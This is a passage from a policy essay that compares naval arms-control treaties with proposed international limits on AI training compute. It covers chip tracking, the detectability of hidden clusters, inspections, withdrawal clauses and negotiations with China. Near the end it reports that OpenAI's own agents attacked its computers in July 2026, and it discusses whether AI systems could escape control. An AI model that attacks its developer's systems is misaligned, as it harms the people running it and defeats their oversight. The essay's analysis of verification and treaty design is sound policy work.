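Inspectors can examine only the chips they know about. Tracking new ones should be feasible because so few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines essential to chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a register could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

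Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but it has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. That effort covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Chips could report their own position, which is closer to happening. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes Nvidia's plan to check the location of chips at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia has not given a start date. The tool covers about 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the world's total. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is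 enough to show that a chip has left the country but not which building it is in.

Satellites can find data centers if they are large enough. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. Smaller sites look ordinary. The table shows what an outsider would see and how long a hidden cluster would need to reach three of the proposed ceilings. The times are based on an H100 doing 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and about a third of that in practice.

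| H100-equivalents | What an outsider sees | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 1 year | 10 years | 950 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 5 weeks | 1 year | 95 years |
| 10,000 | A distinctive site that satellites can usually spot | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |

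Whether compute can work as a treaty measure for AI, as tonnage did for warships, therefore depends on where the ceiling is set. At 10²⁷ operations, a cheat needs a cluster so large that hiding it would be a major undertaking, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 10²⁴, a cluster that nobody could distinguish from a supermarket would be enough, and R Street Institute would be right. As methods improve, the sensible ceiling falls from 10²⁷ towards 10²⁴. At the nine-month halving rate, that takes seven and a half years, or less than four if AI doubles the speed of research. I think the verification researchers have the better argument for now, but compute will eventually stop being a useful measure.

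### Inspectors on site

People can notice things that sensors miss. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research, including sting operations, lie detectors and AI systems that review a company's code. The list also includes full-time resident auditors, a more familiar method because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors could question staff and examine hardware, hiding a training run would be about as hard as getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

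This is persuasive for declared data centres but much less so for undeclared ones. To cover undeclared sites, an agreement would need something like the short-notice inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which members have no right to refuse, though no member has ever requested one.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by December 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The six have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, not to its rivals.

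### What openness gives away

A government or company may refuse inspectors even if it means to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, consider this a major obstacle to arms control. One side needs transparency to be sure that the other is keeping to the limits, but the same transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the first side could exploit in an arms race or a war. For example, the dockyard workers at Gibraltar who discovered that the *Gorizia* was overweight also learned how well armoured it was. An agreement needs enough openness to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

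*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a nuclear example. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

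AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model, while one who sees a battleship's plans still has to build the ship. Daley adds that better AI analysis would find more violations in a given set of records but would also extract more secrets from them, so the loss of secrecy can offset the gain in detection. Daley imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size in advance, with a joint office checking the records. Daley calls this a deliberately demanding case and does not offer it as a model to implement. If a large enough lead in AI could become permanent, a country that expected to fall behind might welcome such a deal, but the leader would have no reason to join.

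The trade-off is much milder for some facts than others. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres is far less sensitive than a record of what runs in them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could therefore exchange chip registers fairly soon. To show what the chips are doing without exposing models and methods, they would need tests that release only a pass or a fail, and those tests depend on the security features that attackers can probably still break.

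### How late is too late

A breach matters less if the other side finds it quickly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4 and 2, restraint holds if dᵏ is at least 1/3, where k is the detection lag in rounds and d is the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one.

Restraint survives a lag of up to ten rounds when d = 0.9 (0.9¹⁰ is 0.349 and 0.9¹¹ is 0.314), but only three when d = 0.7 (0.7³ is 0.343 and 0.7⁴ is 0.240).

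How many years of lag a party can tolerate depends on the technology. The weight d reflects both a party's patience and its confidence that the contest will continue on similar terms. For the navies of the 1920s, a round of one year and a d of 0.9 seem reasonable, which gives ten years to detect a breach. In AI, a round might be three months. A company that thinks a rival could take a permanent lead within a year or two might put d at 0.7, and could then tolerate a lag of only nine months. These figures are illustrative, but d would have to be much higher for AI developers to have as long to detect a breach as the navies had.

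Rival navies also had time to respond, because battleships took about three years to build. A government that discovered a secret ship a year after construction began still had two years before it could fight. Frontier AI training takes months, so if a rival learns of a secret run a year after it starts, the model is already finished and may have helped to train the next one. The closest AI equivalent to building a battleship is building a large data centre, which usually takes a year or more and is hard to hide. Watching construction gives good warning of new capacity, but no warning when a company changes how it uses the capacity it has.

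The detection lag also depends on the method of cheating. A sensor might catch forbidden training on a declared chip within seconds, while a hidden cluster could run undetected for years. The formula should use the longer lag, because a cheater can choose the method that takes longer to detect.

Restraint can hold even if detection is uncertain. Suppose the other side has a fixed probability q of discovering the breach after each round. With the same payoffs, restraint holds if q is at least (1 − d)/(2d), which is about 6% per round when d is 0.9 and 21% when d is 0.7. Two independent methods, each with a 12% chance of discovering the breach, would together have a 23% chance, enough in either case. This is the best argument for combining whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, none of which is reliable alone. The argument fails if one precaution, such as a small and loyal staff, defeats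 all of them at once. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which could end restraint when nobody had broken the pledge.

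## Triggers, responses and exit in AI agreements

Discovering a breach quickly is of little use unless the pledge gives the other parties a way to respond that doesn't destroy it. The naval powers wrote their responses into shared treaties, while each AI company has written its own rules for responding. Researchers have begun to draft the rules a future AI treaty would need for lifting its limits and letting members leave.

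### Competitor clauses and Article 21

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, known as the escalator clause, and the AI companies' competitor clauses both let the party that feels threatened decide whether the threat is real. Nobody can overrule that decision under either kind of clause, but the two differ in what happens after it is made.

| | Article 21 (1930) | Company competitor clauses (2025) |
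|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | Powers outside the limits | Any competitor |
| What the party must state | The class of ship, the amount and the reasons | No amount; some companies must publish the change or argue for it |
| Who hears it | The other two parties | The public or a government, if anyone |
| What the others may do | Increase the same class in proportion | Whatever their own policies allow |

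The difference in the first row matters most. The three naval powers could not cite one another's shipbuilding to justify building more, but once one AI company relaxes its safeguards, the next can cite that as a reason to relax its own.

Stating the amount also helped. In 1936 the Americans knew exactly how many tons of old British destroyers they had to match. Among the companies, OpenAI comes closest to stating an amount, because it has to show that its safeguards are still stricter than the rival's.

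Companies have firmer triggers for their own models than for their rivals' conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. A company can test its own model at any time but knows much less about a rival's unreleased models and safeguards.

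### Three developers and an outsider

Suppose developers A, B and C agree to limit the compute they use for training each year. A and B may each use 100 units and C may use 60, the ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty. D, a developer outside the agreement, then uses 150. The companies' actual clauses concern safeguards, so this example borrows only their structure.

Under a clause like Article XXI of the 1922 treaty, A can call a meeting, but B or C can block any change. If either does, the limits stay at 100, 100 and 60, and a party that cannot accept them has to leave the agreement.

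Under Article 21, A announces that it will add 30 units because of D. B may then add 30 and C may add 18, which brings their totals to 130, 130 and 78. B could still invoke the article and announce a larger increase, but A and C could match that too. The process stops once nobody wants more compute in response to D.

Suppose all three have clauses like Anthropic's of May 2025, which set no minimum. D's use of 150 units releases A from its limit, and A goes to 160 to be safe. B now has two competitors above the old limit and goes to 170. A responds by going to 180, and C uses as much as it can. The clauses don't stop this escalation, though the developers may run out of money or chips.

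OpenAI's April 2025 clause requires a company to stay stricter than the rival it cites. Under this rule, each developer could go to just under D's 150, and B could not cite A's 149 as a reason to pass 150. Escalation would stop below D's level, but C would then be level with A and B, so the ratio would be lost.

Google DeepMind's security rule lets it match similar models. If everyone knew D's figure, A, B and C would all stop at 150. If each in turn overestimated its highest rival by 10% and matched the estimate, A would go to 165, B to about 182 and C to about 200. Under Article 21, they would not have to guess each other's plans, but they would still have to guess D's.

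| Clause | A | B | C | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting only (1922) | 100 | 100 | 60 | At the old limits |
| Proportionate increase (1930) | 130 | 130 | 78 | When nobody wants more to answer D |
| No minimum (Anthropic, May 2025) | 160, then 180 | 170, then 190 | Anything | Nowhere |
| Stricter than the rival (OpenAI, April 2025) | Under 150 | Under 150 | Under 150 | Just below D |
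| Match the rival (Google DeepMind, September 2025) | 150 | 150 | 150 | At D, if the figures are right |
| Delay only if all competitors are careful (Anthropic, February 2026) | No limit | No limit | No limit | Nowhere |

None of these clauses binds D. If D always trains with 20 units more than the largest of the others, any clause that lets them catch up with D will produce a race. Under Article 21, that race would at least move in announced steps. In 1938 both Japan and Germany cited the signatories' escalation as a reason to build bigger ships, although both had already started building them.

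### How long notice has to be

A party can also respond by leaving. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, but the limits bound it until they ended for everybody on 31 December 1936. Of the three largest navies, Japan's was then the last to lay down a new battleship, in November 1937. R Street Institute, which treats Japan's departure as a warning, is wrong to write that Japan withdrew in 1934 and "began unrestricted construction" while the others remained constrained.

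The other powers did keep to the 35,000-ton limit until June 1938, but only because they had signed a new treaty in March 1936, two months after Japan walked out of the talks. The argument is stronger against that treaty, because they signed it knowing that the strongest outsider had refused to join.

Notice of withdrawal is meant to give the other parties time to respond before the one leaving gains an advantage. They are safe if their response takes no longer than the notice period plus the time the leaver then needs to build something useful, counted from the day of notice. Under the naval treaties, notice was two years and building took about three more, so any rival that could respond within about five years was safe.

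In AI, B is much shorter. Suppose a training run takes three months. If the other members have kept their chips and staff together, they might need one month to restart and three to train, so R is four months and one month's notice is enough. If they first have to build a data centre, which takes about a year, R is fifteen months and they need a year's notice. The right notice period therefore depends on how much capacity the agreement has made its members give up.

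The notice a leader needs also changes while the agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's advances and that help shrinks as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that needed nine months to reassemble its research programme would therefore need no notice at first, but more than three months by the end of the second year. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the fall in catch-up time is convincing if chip production continues.

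Longer notice is not always better, because the leaver can use the time to prepare. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a party that gives two years' notice has sixteen times as much compute when it becomes free to train, compared with about 1.6 times as much after four months' notice. The other parties' compute will have grown too, but a leaver that has planned its exit can make better use of the notice period. It can also collect data and test ideas in experiments too small to be covered by limits on large runs. Inspections should therefore become stricter during a notice period.

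Some parties will leave an agreement to get ahead, and the remaining parties then need long notice. Others will leave because an outsider is overtaking them, and they need to act fast. The naval treaties had separate rules for these cases: two years' notice for withdrawal and, from 1930, an escalator clause that took effect at once. An AI agreement with a single withdrawal clause has to compromise between long notice and a fast response.

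### Two drafts with exit rules

The fuller of two recent proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that makes AI more capable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the NATO members sign an agreement with a similar compute limit, and concentrates on how that agreement should end.

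| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | What the leaver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until notice expires | 2 years, ending it for all | Keep to the limits meanwhile |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | Cite extraordinary events |
| START nuclear treaty, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | Cite extraordinary events |
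| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Unlimited | 12 months | Cite extraordinary events and give up its AI chips |
| Finke, 2026 | 5 years, extendable by 2 | 4 months | Cite extraordinary events |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing country would have to use the twelve months to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. After that, the other members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with sanctions, but the draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. The Washington treaty, by contrast, made its members scrap ships when they joined.

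The draft acknowledges that these exit terms go beyond any precedent its researchers could readily find. The terms are weak because a government determined to race is the least likely to surrender its chips, and if that government is the United States or China, the other members could force it to do so only by risking a war. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft's executive council, which would at first include only those two countries, acts by unanimous consensus. Unless the final text excluded the accused country from voting, the council could not find either one in breach without that country's consent, much as any power could block a change under the 1922 treaty.

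On smaller matters, the draft is much faster than the naval treaties. A member accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the main compute thresholds for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

The limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests for this, including years of success in alignment research, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring. Countries could disagree about whether each test had been met. Since amendments need consensus, either leading country could keep the limits in place by refusing to agree that the danger had passed.

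Finke reviewed eight earlier sets of treaties and found that none defined the conditions for ending it once it had succeeded. The proposed solution is to postpone the question. The limits would apply at once for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for raising them. If the members could not accept those conditions, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or let them end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer similarly committed its members to research before they knew what to restrict, but the AI limits would apply from the start.

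The approach is more realistic than asking governments to define safe superintelligence now. But it favours any member that wants the limits to end, because extending them requires agreement. Japan had a similar veto in 1937, when its refusal ended the 14-inch gun limit for everyone. Finke also recognises that developers who expected the agreement to end would spend the final period preparing to train.

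The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and members would need to be free of the agreement's limits by the time an outsider finished. The MIRI draft instead sets twelve months, to allow time to dismantle the departing member's capacity.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success. That treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, since it included a withdrawal provision, which Japan used.

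AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, with a pause of about five years at the end. Five years may also be too long for a pause with fixed terms. In Gan's model, which tests this scenario, each country compares the cost of monitoring with what it gains from cooperating. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating grows more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries also do matched, verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

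The result depends on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking the leader, even temporarily, is decisive. If the goal is instead to reach the most advanced AI first, the leader in the model still wins after restarting on schedule. The months should not be taken literally, but the model is a good reason to review the terms more often than every three years, the interval the MIRI draft allows between conferences.

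Both drafts need inspectors, which arms control agreements have rarely had. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40% of which provided no oversight. The others let members raise concerns, required them to report on themselves, or gave an independent body the right to check. By this classification, the naval treaties relied on self-reporting. Governments made seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

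The study counts treaty provisions and does not measure compliance, so it does not show that unverified agreements fail. It does suggest that the inspections in both drafts would be politically unusual. Wan and colleagues propose that willing states could instead set a deadline and vote, as they did for the cluster munitions ban, which 111 states signed but the United States, Russia and China did not. A frontier AI agreement without the United States and China would limit very few of the developers that train the strongest models.

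### Would China accept second place?

In 1922, Japan accepted a limit of 60% of American capital ship tonnage because it expected to lose a building race and because the Americans agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific. In 1934, it demanded equality. Any agreement that preserves an American lead in AI would put China in a position similar to Japan's.

China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's September essay by calling it "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Singer thinks the position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not were both trying to contain China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.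 Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) quotes an American who raised Cold War arms control with a Chinese counterpart, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

How unequal a deal would be depends on what it limits. A pause on all development preserves whatever gap exists on the day it starts. Hughes likewise preserved existing gaps when he based the naval ratio on existing strength. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months.

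A single ceiling on the size of training runs, like the one in the MIRI draft, would instead apply equally to the United States and China. Japan asked for such a "common upper limit" in 1934, and it would settle the question of status. But it would also let China catch up to the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A common ceiling is therefore easier for Beijing to accept than a pause, and harder for Washington.

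*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Harding also used a threat in 1921, but his was to build more ships, which the United States could do without Japan's cooperation. Trade restrictions hurt both sides, and China can retaliate.

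ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has been willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade has already changed American chip policy. That makes a new American threat less believable.

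Chips are the obvious thing to withhold, but China may not want them enough. The Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026. By May, according to The Washington Times, the American commerce secretary had testified that no sales were final and that China's own policy was an obstacle. Restrictions have also pushed China to develop substitutes. Tech Policy Press reports that its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has reached 7-nanometre production without the most advanced machines and has reportedly made 5-nanometre chips, though with low yields and at high cost. The controls may still have slowed China, but the threat to withhold chips weakens as China learns to make its own.

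Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that talks on AI risk should stay separate from the economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". An account linked to Chinese state television had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt at containment, and a trade threat would seem to confirm that suspicion.

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, makes nearly the opposite criticism (NIPP 2026). It says that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid their obligations. If so, a pacing deal without penalties would be worth little. Trade measures might work better as a penalty for a proven breach than as a threat to make China sign, because China could avoid the penalty by complying. The naval treaties had no penalties.

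An offer would probably help more than a threat in getting China to agree. Kato Tomosaburo needed the freeze on Pacific bases to justify Japan's lower naval ratio at home. The MIRI draft lets members keep using AI chips under supervision, and guaranteed access to those chips could be an equivalent concession to China, if it still wants foreign chips by then.

Narrower deals do not have to settle how the countries rank. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judges a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. A brake tied to a warning sign would restrict whichever country's models triggered the sign, but the leading country would probably reach most signs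 first and so face most of the restrictions.

### Outsiders and politics at home

An agreement has to account for developers who don't join. According to Scher and colleagues, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and a developer elsewhere would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The gap between American companies is even smaller. Leicht warned in his interview with Singer that if one major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as before. Britain faced a similar problem when France and Italy stayed outside the cruiser limits, but it could see and count their ships.

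Open-weight models make the outsider problem harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A limit on new training does not affect such a model, although the MIRI draft separately forbids further training of a finished model above 10²³ operations. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about seven months to do that much work. Smaller modifications would be legal. An agreement that covers open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication, while the developer still controls the only copies.

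Investors also limit what a company can promise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company has to pay for those chips even if it stops using them for training. Restraint saved governments money in 1922, but a company that slows its research may save nothing. It can recover some of the expense by using the chips to serve customers instead, so investors would resist a slowdown in research less than a halt in sales.

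Employees of AI companies often push for stricter limits, and at least some are experts who can refuse to work without them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Most naval experts of the 1920s, by contrast, thought the treaty limits too strict, and in Japan opponents of the limits eventually forced out the officers who defended them.

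It should also be clear in advance who has the power to use a clause. Japan's 1930 quarrel over who could set the size of its fleet helped destroy the treaty's supporters. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company name the person who can stop a training run and show that somebody has used or tested that power. They compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

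Changes of government are harder to guard against. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined and then gave notice again four years later. Its chip policy has also shifted. The Biden administration banned exports to China of chips above a fixed performance level, aiming to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", as its national security adviser put it (quoted in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). The second Trump administration has signalled a return to preserving only a relative advantage. Japan's promise of 1922 did not outlast Kato Tomosaburo's influence, and a Chinese negotiator has reason to doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who makes it.

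Inspections cannot stop a state from leaving an agreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders and relative power change. Japan's departure from the naval treaties fits this argument closely, because the other powers could count its battleships and it left anyway.

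### Where the naval comparison fails

The naval treaties bound governments that owned their fleets, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. Private ownership makes voluntary pledges harder, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to and shareholders may object. But it makes binding rules easier to enforce, because a government can inspect, fine or close a company within its borders, and no court could do that to the Japanese navy. This difference favours rules made by governments over pledges between companies.

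A navy that sank a battleship knew it was gone, but software can be copied, so nobody can be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Stolen models can also reach countries outside an agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that nuclear arms control offers AI a good model for rules but not for enforcement. It favors restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. These are worth having, but they would not slow the development of more capable models.

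Copying does favour restraint in one way, since a follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down once the leader stops producing anything new. This is why the leader in Gan's model can halt for twelve months with a lead of only six months. A navy that stopped building did not slow its rivals in this way.

The last difference is that a battleship was dangerous mainly to other countries, while an AI system may also endanger its builder, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its own agents attacked its computers. This danger favours restraint because it reduces the reward for cheating. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both advance. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from joint restraint and 3.2 from cheating successfully, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the other numbers unchanged, cheating becomes worse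 than joint restraint once the risk from a lone advance passes 34%. The game is then an assurance game, in which a believable pledge can be enough to secure restraint.

The danger of losing control of AI discourages cheating only if governments believe in it. Naval officers in 1922 already believed that a rival's battleships were dangerous, but governments disagree about whether the newest AI systems could escape control. The danger also doesn't protect against a rival that underestimates it. A government that puts the risk of advancing alone at 20% will still be tempted to cheat, even if its rival puts it at 40% and would never do so.
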